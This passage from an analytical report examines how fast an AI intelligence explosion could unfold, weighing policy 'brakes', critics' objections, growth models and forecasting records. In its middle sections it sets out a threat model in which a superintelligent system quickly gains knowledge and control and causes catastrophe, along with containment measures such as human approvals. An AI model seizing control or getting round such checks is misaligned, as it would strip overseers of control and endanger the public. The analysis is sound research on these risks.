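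A second reply is that today's politics would not support anything stronger. This is plausible for a treaty, since McGuire thinks the September summit may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. The claim is less clearly true of policy within the United States. The Institute for Progress cites a recent Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Fourteen states are considering a moratorium, and New York has paused permits for the largest new data centres. Many voters would apparently accept restrictions on AI. The authors fear that politicians would choose a blunt plan after a serious accident if no better one were ready.

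Preparation may also make a later decision to slow down more likely. Today, officials can reject a proposal to limit automated research because nobody could check whether China was complying. If devices for checking compliance existed and inspectors had tested them, that objection would be much weaker, and opponents of a limit would need another reason.

Congress could go further without fixing the response in advance. It could pass a law requiring the president, within fourteen days of research crossing a threshold, to publish a decision on whether to slow it down, with reasons. The president could still choose to do nothing.

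### Whether the measures are neutral between forecasts

Some low-regret measures appeal to people who disagree about the future, as they are meant to. A sceptic who expects no takeoff can still want hospitals and power companies to be harder to hack. RAND researchers argue that resilience mostly protects profits and competitive positions if AI turns out fairly safe, but could decide whether organisations or even nations survive if it does not. A sceptic would therefore spend something on resilience, and someone who expects the worst would spend more.

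Other measures depend more heavily on a forecast. Seven of the 23 aim to extend the American lead, and they work best if rivals find it hard to catch up. According to the essay that Kritik Bakis republished, chip controls would become essentially useless if China developed a good alternative to American chips. Two of the seven would also make it easier to build data centres and their power supply. The extra computing power could go to safety research and to customers if the United States later used its brake. Otherwise, much of it could go to automated research, and the takeoff might arrive sooner.

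The measures also take different amounts of time. According to an Energy Department review cited by the institute, a new power line takes about a decade on average from first plans to completion. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median estimate, a line begun now will be finished too late to help in that takeoff. The authors concede that companies or governments may want an agreement before the verification devices are ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. Anyone deciding which measures to pay for first therefore has to guess at the timing.

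Frelinger and Mueller's approach is also better suited to a long transition. Frelinger said on the podcast that the transition might last much longer than some people imagine, because AI will develop unevenly across fields. That would give a country time to become resilient, whereas in a takeoff lasting a few months it would have only the defences it had already built.

The institute's five criteria also guard against doing too much. They rule out measures that would be expensive if the danger proved unlikely, would hold back useful AI or would invite abuse. None of them requires that the measures be enough if a takeoff came quickly. A set of policies could meet all five and still leave the United States without an agreed way to slow an intelligence explosion, even if it had excellent information about one.

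## The case against building policy on takeoff forecasts

Some critics doubt that a government will need an agreed way to slow an intelligence explosion, though few of them think AI is unimportant. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the case for superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate its own development, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far. Most of the critics' objections concern speed, and they rest on separate grounds, so answering one may not answer the others.

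### Effects arrive at the speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Even if a company invents a better AI method quickly, someone still has to turn it into a product, and a hospital that wants the product has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators.

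Electric motors barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Developers also have to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each larger trial had to be safe enough for public roads.

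Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because they expect the benefits and risks of AI to come mainly from its use. In their view, a sudden advance in a laboratory would still leave society years to adjust.

Their opponents reply that a takeoff needs fast adoption in only one industry. Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit whole files. This change took a few years and didn't require rebuilding factories or waiting for regulators. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage saying that METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, though outsiders cannot check this estimate.

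Critics answer that laboratories cannot learn everything from internal testing. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra restates the argument. Developers of a travel-booking agent, for example, have to let it fail in real conditions, wait for the data, and find customers willing to test it. This is a good reason to expect slow progress towards AI that can do most jobs, but a weaker one to expect slow progress in AI research, where a company can run experiments in its own data centre and needs only its own employees as testers.

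Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded two points that matter for policy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may therefore protect people's jobs without protecting them from cyberattacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case on attacks depends on defenders keeping up. They also accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless/until there’s a discontinuity" and explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement.

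### Risks that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument would apply even if adoption were fast. They call a risk speculative if it may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and more measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different, because no observation made now will reveal whether leaders will start one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, like the asteroid.

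They conclude that governments should pay for research to reduce the uncertainty but should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They also object to multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would cause, as in the earlier calculation about whether to buy a brake. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI takeoffs, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

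The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that governments can label a risk speculative and then give it low priority. The asteroid example supports this. If astronomers had needed eight years to refine the orbit and engineers had needed six to build a spacecraft to deflect it, the engineers would have had to start before anyone knew whether the risk was zero. A government that refuses to estimate the chance of a takeoff still has to decide whether to prepare, and if it does nothing, it acts as though the chance were small. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against measures that are costly and hard to reverse, since a made-up number is a poor reason to impose them.

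### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 members of both camps spent two days at the CSET workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. With Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had brought them together, they turned the discussion into an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

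Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Both also accept that the world will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree about how it would be developed. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect automated AI research to produce it, while Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory because it would have to learn from long contact with the world.

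High benchmark scores would not settle this disagreement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to reliably book a flight in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The two camps' agreement on policy is more useful. Both want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to employ people who understand AI. They also agree that AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. A government could therefore require companies to report on their automated research without first deciding whose forecast is right. The camps do not agree on a treaty such as Plan A or on a duty to stop.

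### Hanson on small innovations and early effort

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had begun a similar argument in 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky believed that a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He wrote that year that self-improvement, once past a critical point, would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less" (quoted in Luuk 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

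Hanson replied that economic growth has mostly come from many small innovations, spread across firms that buy from and copy one another. Suppose an industry finds 1,000 useful improvements in a year and its best company finds 50 of them. If AI makes that company three times as inventive, it finds 150, but it still needs the 950 found elsewhere, so it cannot leave the rest of the world behind. On this view, governments will have no single project to watch or bomb.

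But Hanson's argument is mainly about how widely people would share the gains, and he thought the world economy might one day double in weeks or months. A legislature would find growth that fast hard to handle, however many companies took part.

Automated research could also undermine the argument, even if every improvement is small. If the company in the example ran enough AI researchers to find 5,000 improvements a year, it would no longer depend on the other 950. Hanson's supporters can respond that the AI researchers would compete for the same chips and that rivals would copy the results. How much the competition for chips would slow the company down depends on the returns to research effort.

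Hanson also thought that most of the work on AI risk should wait until the systems existed, though he was content for a few people to study it early. He argued that people who tackle a problem long before it takes shape don't know which details will matter, so they waste most of their effort. An engineer in 1900 who tried to write rules for air traffic control would have known nothing about radar or jet engines. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that people in the first Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for factories but could not have predicted computers.

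In a 2017 post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson made an exception for a sudden takeoff by one project, which he accepted would justify early work because there would be no later chance, but he considered such a takeoff unlikely. The objection is also weaker than it was in 2008. Governments now know which companies might automate AI research, roughly how those companies train their models, and where many of their data centres are. The objection still applies to detailed rules for a superintelligence that nobody has seen, and it would be a fair criticism of a treaty containing such rules.

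### A chain of six conditions

Even if someone builds a superintelligence, several other things have to happen before it causes a sudden catastrophe. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu in Estonia, divides the process into six conditions:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It may already have the knowledge it would need to cause a catastrophe.
3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
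4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It, or whoever directs it, quickly uses that ability to do so.

Either the second or the third condition must hold, along with all the others. Luuk uses "quickly" to mean within minutes to a couple of weeks.

Luuk finds the third condition especially doubtful when the system must invent something physical. A superintelligence might immediately think of a better drug, but chemists would still need days or weeks to make it, and clinical trials would take years. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and measurements that later generations accumulated. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

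In a simulation of this bottleneck, an agent chooses which hypotheses to test from a list in which a share *r* are productive. Its intelligence, *b*, is the probability that it picks the best one; otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If 10% of hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent agent with *b* = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an ordinary one with *b* = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses become, the superintelligent agent cannot be more than nine times as fast (0.9 / 0.1). Each test took 100 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one, and even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

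This ceiling follows from how the model defines intelligence. The agent can only choose from the list, and every test takes a fixed time. A real researcher might invent a faster test, or find a calculation that makes the test unnecessary. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and does not present the model as a forecast of real systems.

Luuk does not put probabilities on the conditions, but invented ones show why such a chain is reassuring. Suppose each condition has the average probability in the first column below, with the second and third combined. The fifth is certain because, in Luuk's model, it follows from the others. If the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a 4% chance of catastrophe, although no single condition looks very unlikely.

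| Condition | Average | World with weak barriers | World with strong barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| It has the knowledge or gets it quickly | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| It quickly gains control | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Knowledge and control are enough | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| It quickly does harm | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| All of them | 4% if independent | 40% | 0.01% |

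But the conditions are probably not independent. Whatever makes a system superintelligent should also help it learn quickly and get past security, and a company careless enough to give AI wide access to its systems may have been careless about alignment too. The last two columns describe two possible worlds, each with a 50% chance. Each step has the same average probability as before, but the chance of catastrophe is now halfway between 40% and 0.01%, or about 20%, which is five times what it was when the conditions were independent.

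The six conditions also describe only one route to catastrophe. Luuk says they are sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary, since one could also happen by accident or more slowly, over months to years. A system that needed three months of experiments would fail the third condition and still outpace almost any legislature.

Luuk makes an exception for digital work, where a system can run tests at computer speed. AI research is largely digital, although training runs and experiments take time. The physical bottleneck is therefore a better reason to doubt that a superintelligence could quickly build new weapons than that AI could quickly become superintelligent.

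Luuk would spend less effort on limiting AI's intelligence and more on limiting its access and knowledge. For example, an AI might draft a change to a power grid, but two people with physical keys would have to approve it. In the simulation, requiring approvals cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 in the digital setting. Luuk also argues that if a takeoff were fast, no operator could reduce a system's intelligence as quickly as the system increased it, so people would need to have containment ready beforehand. Luuk, though a critic of takeoff scenarios, therefore recommends acting in advance, but the recommended locks and permissions would be useful at any takeoff speed.

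### The costs of a brake and the powers behind it

Slowing AI development could do harm even if the danger is real. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe government intervention as more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue mainly against attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Governments have used decades of inspections and diplomacy, and sometimes military force, to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This was possible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leaders within months.

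A government determined to stop AI from spreading would therefore keep needing more power. It might begin by controlling chip exports, then license new models, ban models that anyone can download, and finally restrict what researchers publish or where they travel. The paper asks supporters of intervention to say where they would stop.

Restricting a technology can deprive society of its benefits. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Security tools that find software flaws far faster than people can were also freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them.

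These examples concern technology that is dangerous mainly when criminals use it. In a takeoff, the danger could come from the company's own system before any customer had used it, so a limit on automated research would restrict the organisation creating the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan also treat a delay of a few months from a restriction as a modest gain, which is reasonable if AI spreads over decades. But in a takeoff lasting five months, a three-month delay could be most of the time available.

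The US administration also refused to slow AI development in autumn 2026. President Trump said on 26 September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Earlier that month he had argued that AI needs no guardrail except a strong, smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He did sign an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

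Kapoor and Narayanan share the administration's concern that limits would hold the industry back. But the administration's other reason, that a capable president is the best safeguard, does not fit easily with the critics' case. They distrust unilateral presidential power and want Congress to pass laws and pay for defences. A president who relied on his own judgement would face few fixed limits if he changed his mind.

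### Resilience, and what it does in a fast takeoff

Most of these critics would rather make society better at absorbing harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say institutions should respond nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". For bioweapons, this approach means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. For hacking, it means paying experts to find flaws in the software that schools, hospitals and power companies use.

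In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Brian Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to correct mistakes. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable. A country competing in AI should therefore judge its policy by the benefits that remain after subtracting the damage from accidents.

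Suppose one country adopts advanced AI first and gains $100 billion a year, but loses $60 billion a year to accidents and attacks. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $20 billion a year. Four years after the first country started, both are $160 billion better off, and from then on the second country is ahead. This gives a government a reason to invest in resilience even if it cares only about winning.

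The example assumes that the second country gets its four years. In a fast takeoff, the leader might gain ground every month until it could prevent anyone else from catching up. Resilience would still help in the meantime. Hospitals that could run without their computers would survive more attacks, and requiring human approval would slow an AI's attempts to gain control. But these defences would not slow the research, and a government could not build many of them in five months. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this work, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to provide the money.

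Some resilience measures could make a takeoff harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging competition and openly released models, which spread defensive tools and keep power from concentrating. They acknowledge this might make a superintelligence harder to contain, so they also want governments to be ready to change policy if AI's trajectory changes.

That readiness would need some of the preparations that supporters of a brake want, such as people inside the companies who could report an acceleration and a lawful way to order a slowdown. If a takeoff began with only defences in place, a government would probably have to rely on emergency declarations and executive orders, the kind of intervention that Kapoor and Narayanan most want to avoid.

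## How well takeoff speed can be predicted

Resilience, rules and treaties all depend on how long a takeoff lasts. Plan A, for example, assumes about two months between expert-level AI and superintelligence. If the gap were twenty times as long, governments would have more than three years to respond.

For decades people argued about takeoff speed with almost no data. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to calculate it from spending, chips and software progress. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Newer work concentrates on software, where AI could speed up its own development the fastest, and can draw on some evidence from inside AI companies.

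### The growth model

Most current estimates use a formula that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. In the AI version, A is the level of software, meaning how much a company gets out of its chips. If A doubles, the company can do the same job with half the computing power. R is research effort, and c is a constant:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

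As long as people do the research, progress at a company with a fixed staff slows as the easy ideas run out. Chan and colleagues point to this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Once AI does all the research, a company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If β is larger, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β, so the boundary between the two outcomes is r = 1.

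The table shows three examples in which β is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 14 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 15 days |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000 times as efficient) | 15 years | 5 years | 23 months |

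Software improves a thousandfold in all three cases. At r = 1.4, the first five doublings take 19 months and the next five take less than five months. If the formula held indefinitely, software would become infinitely efficient after about 25 months. That cannot happen, so the formula must stop working before then.

Even an exact value of r would not give the speed of a takeoff. The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on λ − β. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1, ten doublings take 23 months. Halving both leaves r at 1.4, but ten doublings then take 35 months.

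### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in research effort with past growth in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* made this comparison for software research, the closest available stand-in for AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

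The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error). Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and the intervals for the other two subfields extend below 1, in one case to 0.38.

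Chan and colleagues used these figures to calculate the five-week rate, which is ten times today's pace. They averaged the three subfields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a model. Software improves ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take 17 months.

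The time to reach the tenfold pace depends heavily on where r falls in the interval for language models. With β at 1 and the same first doubling, it would take about five months if r is 3.21 and about seven years if r is 1.07.

The data could also be misleading in either direction. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including outside research would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction. Companies were adding computing power rapidly throughout the period, and some software ideas work much better in large models, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on having more chips. The estimates also measure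 the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the computing power needed to run one.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort differently, using OpenAI's staff and computing power after late 2022. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled. They estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and gave it the same weight in research effort. On these figures, r is about 0.96, just below the boundary.

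They then make a more important adjustment because, in a software-driven intelligence explosion, the AI workforce grows but the stock of chips stays the same. If chips account for two-thirds of research effort, a growing workforce raises only the remaining third, and every estimate of r must be divided by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.63, so progress fades instead of reaching ten times its present pace. Chan and colleagues say their calculation ignores limits on computing power, so their figure of a year and a half applies only if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

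### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

A million AI researchers might need few experiments because they choose them well, or they might all have to wait for the same machines. Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing by the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company can use more of one in place of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

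In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how the mix of staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. One version of their analysis put the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing at 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible. The other put it at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would all but rule out an explosion, since automated research could then cause one only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans would have caused one anyway.

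The same facts can support both results. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity is then 2, and the laboratory seems very willing to replace people with chips. But suppose also that its largest models now need 100 times as much computing as before, and that researchers learn only from experiments of that size. Each experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the laboratory still runs as many per researcher as before. It has not replaced any experiments with labour, so the elasticity is zero.

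The second result provides less independent evidence than it appears to. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the amount used for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The whole analysis also has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

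The dispute depends largely on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might learn to do it better. If experiments have to grow with the models, more efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for both by the same proportion.

Computing could also limit progress at the training stage. If new algorithms work well only in very large models, a company with a fixed number of chips cannot benefit from them, however many its AI invents. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that many analyses of a software intelligence explosion ignored this limit, and that some underestimated how fast software had been improving, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have.

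Tasks that AI cannot do could hold research back even with unlimited chips. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on research using the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at the same speed as before. Research would go ten times as fast, and a smarter AI would speed it up further only if it could do more of the tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model of both hardware and software in which automation can still cause an explosion if it spreads fast enough, but they know of no data on which tasks will remain.

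### How strong the feedback is now

The calculations so far begin when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three effects: how much better algorithms improve a model, how much a better model adds to research effort, and how much extra research effort improves algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

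They have rough figures for two of the links. Software efficiency and research effort have each been growing about threefold a year, so they put the return to research at 1. They measure a model's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Tripling training compute raises the score by about seven points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. On these figures, the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

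The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, and the engineers probably overestimated the gain. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have needed to make research about 11 times as productive.

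Plausible changes to the inputs could reverse this result. It relies on an estimate of threefold yearly software progress, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a tenfold estimate. Using the tenfold estimate and keeping the other inputs the same would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which the reported gains would exceed. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be about 4% a point, below that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

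Crossing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose training a model consists of two steps that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, but further improvements can't reduce it below 50. Progress would surge and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think it is likely, because AI does best at tasks where it can quickly check whether a change worked.

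Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent doing R&D to a robot that helps to pick apples, which may clear the low branches quickly but be no use higher up. METR tested something similar using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. When METR set six AI models to work on an entry that people had already highly optimised, with up to $10,000 of computing, the models made only small contributions.

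AI could also improve rapidly at coding and mathematics without becoming much better at work that is harder to check. Takeoff would then be fast for algorithms but slower for most of the economy. A government might face a sudden change in cyberattacks well before a sudden change in employment.

### How short each round can get

The growth formula treats improvement as continuous, but companies improve AI in rounds. They develop a method, train a model with it, and use the model to work on the next method. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that most takeoff models wrongly leave it out.

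He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers design faster computers. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so that computers become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, which is about how long some training runs last, the doubling time would shrink to three months and stay there. Computers would then become sixteen times faster each year, which is still extraordinary but is a steady rate.

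Ord proves that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time (the length of each round of improvement) falls towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks this highly unlikely. He finds it plausible that progress will instead speed up as AI takes over people's work, settle at a fast steady rate when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and level off as it approaches some limit. The minimum length of a round varies greatly with the type of improvement. AI could rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training models takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The fast improvements would probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

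This makes early signs of acceleration hard to interpret. If an AI system's abilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, some economic models would imply that they were on course to become infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that the same figures also fit growth that keeps accelerating but always stays finite. Real limits would eventually end either kind of growth, and three months of data cannot show at what level.

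The choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to be accelerating. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A tenfold increase in the pace of software efficiency gains might therefore correspond to a much smaller or larger change in what AI can do.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

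No one has yet been able to check a forecast of takeoff speed against an actual takeoff. Forecasts of ordinary AI progress can be checked, and they have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* put the whole takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but the group considered this a worse guide. The paper calculates that at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before, which would delay the takeoff further unless automated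 research made up the difference.

The AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. It published the scenario before METR released a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a later reply to a reader, it said that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high and that the speed-up reached about that level only in late 2025. This mistake matters more than a wrong benchmark score because the speed-up drives the takeoff in the scenario.

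The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found that experts had instead underestimated progress on benchmarks. The predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, have a mixed record. He predicted that AI would reach human-level general ability by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by a single forum author, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly released models would become less important.

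Surveys about the takeoff itself show how much experts disagree, but not who is right. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. That answer had barely changed since 2016, despite the release of ChatGPT and the advances that led to it. This suggests that respondents relied more on how plausible the argument sounded than on new evidence.

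In August 2025, METR reported forecasts of whether the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. These forecasts are compatible with the survey of AI researchers, since someone could think automation would cause a huge acceleration but doubt that it would happen by 2029.

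### Why a good record may not carry over

A forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly up to the day AI takes over research and still be badly wrong about what follows. Suppose one forecaster believes r is 0.7 and another believes it is 1.4. While people do the research, both can extrapolate the same trend and get the same score. Once research is fully automated, the first expects the next thousandfold improvement in software to take 15 years, and the second expects 23 months. Their track records would not help a government choose between them.

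Past trends come from a period when staff, spending and computing power grew together and people chose the experiments. In a software-driven takeoff, AI labour would grow much faster than the number of chips, so a forecaster's good record is mainly evidence that they understand the earlier conditions. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones designed his formula for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times within a few years. The formula also sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones and some experiments take time.

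The revised dates for *AI 2027* have the same problem. Applying the 65% pace to the whole scenario postpones the takeoff and stretches it from 12 months to about 18. The evidence from 2025 supports postponing the start but is much less informative about the length, because progress that year still depended mainly on people. A takeoff that began two years late could last four months, or never speed up.

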